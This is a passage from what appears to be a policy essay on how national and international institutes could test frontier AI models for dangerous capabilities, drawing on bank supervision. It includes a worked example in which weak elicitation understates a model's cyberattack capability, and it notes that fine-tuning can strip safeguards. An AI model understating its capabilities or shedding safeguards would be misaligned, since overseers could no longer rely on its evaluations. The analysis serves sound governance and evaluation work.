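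The tenfold figure is approximate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change in either direction would put the yearly rise between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The task lengths were less certain, because a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3.

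The gain in ability behind a tenfold increase in task length also varies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that work inside AI companies is messier than the tests. At 80% reliability, extrapolations of METR's trend gave a task length 33 times what OpenAI had measured on its own work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so the trend does not show how quickly models are approaching a biological threshold. Even if progress in biology were half as fast, task length would rise roughly threefold during a year's wait.

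The tests can fit within a shorter schedule. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model to complete about a thousand runs and review suspicious results. Keeping the tests hard enough is more difficult. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. By November it had built harder tasks, on which public models reached up to 27 hours.

An institute could save time by approving a developer's test methods before the model is ready, then checking only whether the developer followed them. It could also set the threshold low enough to allow for progress between tests. Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete 40-hour tasks, and the institute tests the developer's newest model every three months. If task length can grow by a factor of 1.8 in that period, the threshold should be about 22 hours. With yearly tests, it would have to be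 about four hours, which would restrict many harmless models.

Testing only before release would also miss a model that the developer already uses internally. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want any agreement with developers to include access to unreleased systems.

### Whether an international body should judge a single model

The international bodies in banking judge rules and supervisors, while supervisors, including the ECB, decide on individual models. This division suits banking because a supervisor's mistake usually takes years to cause a loss, and its own country's depositors and taxpayers bear much of the cost. It suits an AI capability threshold less well, because reviewers might report that an institute's methods were weak only long after a dangerous model had spread around the world. To trigger a halt, an international body would need a power that the banking arrangement does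 not include.

There is a good case for adding international review. A government that wants its AI industry to lead the world has a reason to accept a developer's low risk score, and other countries have few defences. A host supervisor can make a foreign bank keep capital in the host country, but banning a foreign AI model would not protect anyone from a virus made with it elsewhere. A common trigger would also ease the fear of falling behind, since competitors would face the same rule. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national institutes would audit models above a compute limit and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable. The audits would also cover security and the developer's governance.

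The main argument against it is that the countries with the leading developers would probably refuse. The US order on frontier models rules out a mandatory licence, and the agreement between the United States and China covers only the exchange of information. Even in banking, the EU kept rules that the Basel Committee had criticised. Euro-area governments did hand model approval to the ECB, but only in a severe crisis and in return for shared rescue money, and AI oversight has no comparable bargain to offer.

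An international trigger could also set off a worldwide halt by mistake, which would be expensive. If current tests cannot certify that a model is safe, they will sometimes make a safe model look dangerous. Officials may be more open with reviewers who cannot punish them, so giving reviewers a veto could leave them with worse evidence.

A narrower power might be easier to accept. Institutes from several countries could issue a joint finding that a model had crossed a threshold, and each country's law would specify in advance how to respond. This would resemble the EBA's mediation between bank supervisors. The finding would have legal force only in countries that had agreed to it, but an institute or court elsewhere could cite it.

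America's allies could also get a say without a treaty. Nguyen and colleagues suggest reserving seats for allied governments on an American standards body. This would give Britain or Japan some influence over decisions about American models, but none over Chinese ones.

### Few developers, few testers and many secrets

The ECB supervises 112 banking groups, while only a few companies build the most capable AI models. A national institute could therefore give each company a permanent team and test every important release, whereas the ECB had to choose a sample of loan models.

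The small number of developers also causes problems. An institute has few comparable companies to benchmark against, and it can hardly publish anonymous results, because readers would guess whose they were. Each developer also has more bargaining power than any single bank. If one of five companies stops cooperating, an institute that relies on voluntary access loses a fifth of it. International peer review would also suffer, because few countries have experience overseeing a leading developer.

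Qualified testers are even scarcer. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) named six outside organisations that tested for large-scale risks, and described the list as incomplete. The number has since grown, but METR still tells readers not to treat its published results as complete, because its capacity is limited. At one point in 2026 it had no results for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7.

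Bank supervisors are short of staff too, but they can recruit from a large profession of auditors and risk managers. Nguyen and colleagues want to create a similar profession for AI, with stable careers and scholarships in return for public service. They also want rules on conflicts of interest, so that testers do not treat the work as a step towards a job at a developer. Developers would lend engineers to build shared testing tools. These measures would not produce many experienced testers within a year or two.

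Secrecy can limit what evaluators publish even when they get access. Bank supervisors can demand documents by law and must keep them confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on voluntary access, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose when a finding depended on missing evidence. Readers therefore know which findings depend on evidence they cannot see, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

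An institute with legal powers could share such evidence with other institutes without publishing it. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings for everyone, detailed findings for the developer, and classified details for officials with clearance. They want to settle these levels of access before the first dangerous discovery, because officials tend to classify more and more when the rules are vague. Institutes in other countries would also need some of the classified details, or they would be like a host supervisor that knows a bank's model has approval but not why.

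### A developer scores 38% and an institute 52%

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can carry out the steps of a serious cyberattack. The test has 200 tasks, and a score of 50% triggers strict safeguards. The developer uses simple prompts and gives the model one attempt at each task, and the model scores 38%. An executive signs off on the result and prepares a public release.

Under bank-style rules, a separate team inside the company would first have to challenge the result. It would try stronger methods and record every setting in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test. If that team reported to the executive who wanted the release, or just ran the same prompts again, it might confirm the score of 38%. The floor in the earlier example would raise that to only 43%, still below the threshold.

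The national institute then gets the model for 30 days. It begins by repeating the developer's method and gets 39%, which makes a clerical error unlikely. Next, it adds stronger methods one at a time:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Developer's prompts | 39% |
| Better prompts | 43% |
| Better prompts and software tools | 49% |
| Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning | 52% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 38% and 52%. With 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so two runs of the same method would differ by at least 14 points less than 1% of the time. The developer's method was too weak. The institute cannot tell from the scores whether the developer chose it deliberately, but the developer has to correct it either way.

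It is less clear that the model has crossed the threshold. If its true score with the institute's method were exactly 50%, it would still score 52% or more about 31% of the time. The test would need about 1,700 tasks for a score of 52% to be strong evidence that the true score is above 50%. The developer can fairly point this out, but the institute can answer that users will keep finding better methods after the release, so even the score the institute measured may be too low. The rules should therefore state in advance which side gets the benefit of the doubt.

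The developer might also object to the fine-tuning, without which the model scored 49%. Whether this objection is sound depends on how the model is released. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so 52% is the relevant score. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta for testing whether Llama 3 would refuse harmful requests without considering that users could cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. If the model stays on the company's computers and customers cannot fine-tune it, 49% is closer to what they could achieve, unless somebody steals the weights.

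An institute that relies on voluntary access could give the developer its results and perhaps publish them, but the developer could go ahead anyway. With a bank supervisor's powers, the institute could choose something between approval and refusal. It could allow approved organisations to use the model under close monitoring, forbid publication of the weights, and give the developer six weeks to run a larger test. If the developer refused, the conservative default would apply, keeping the model under the strict safeguards.

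In that case the international layer would have little to do. It would matter more if the developer's home institute accepted 38% and a foreign institute got 52%. Under a procedure like the one for banks, the foreign institute could restrict the model in its own country and complain to the home institute. Peer reviewers might later examine how the home institute checks developers' tests. After six to twelve months they could publish a poor grade and recommend stronger methods, but by then the most capable models might complete tasks three to ten times as long. Their report would not decide whether this model had crossed the threshold.

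With the narrower international power, a panel of institutes would receive both sets of records and have perhaps two weeks to decide. Only approved organisations could use the model in the meantime. The panel would ask a third institute to repeat the test. A score of 53% would confirm that the developer's method was too weak but would not prove that the true score was above 50%. The panel would then apply the agreed rule for doubtful cases and might declare that the model had crossed the threshold. A home country that had agreed to act on such findings would have to impose the strict safeguards. Without such an agreement, the panel could only publish the three scores, and the home government would decide whether to act on them.
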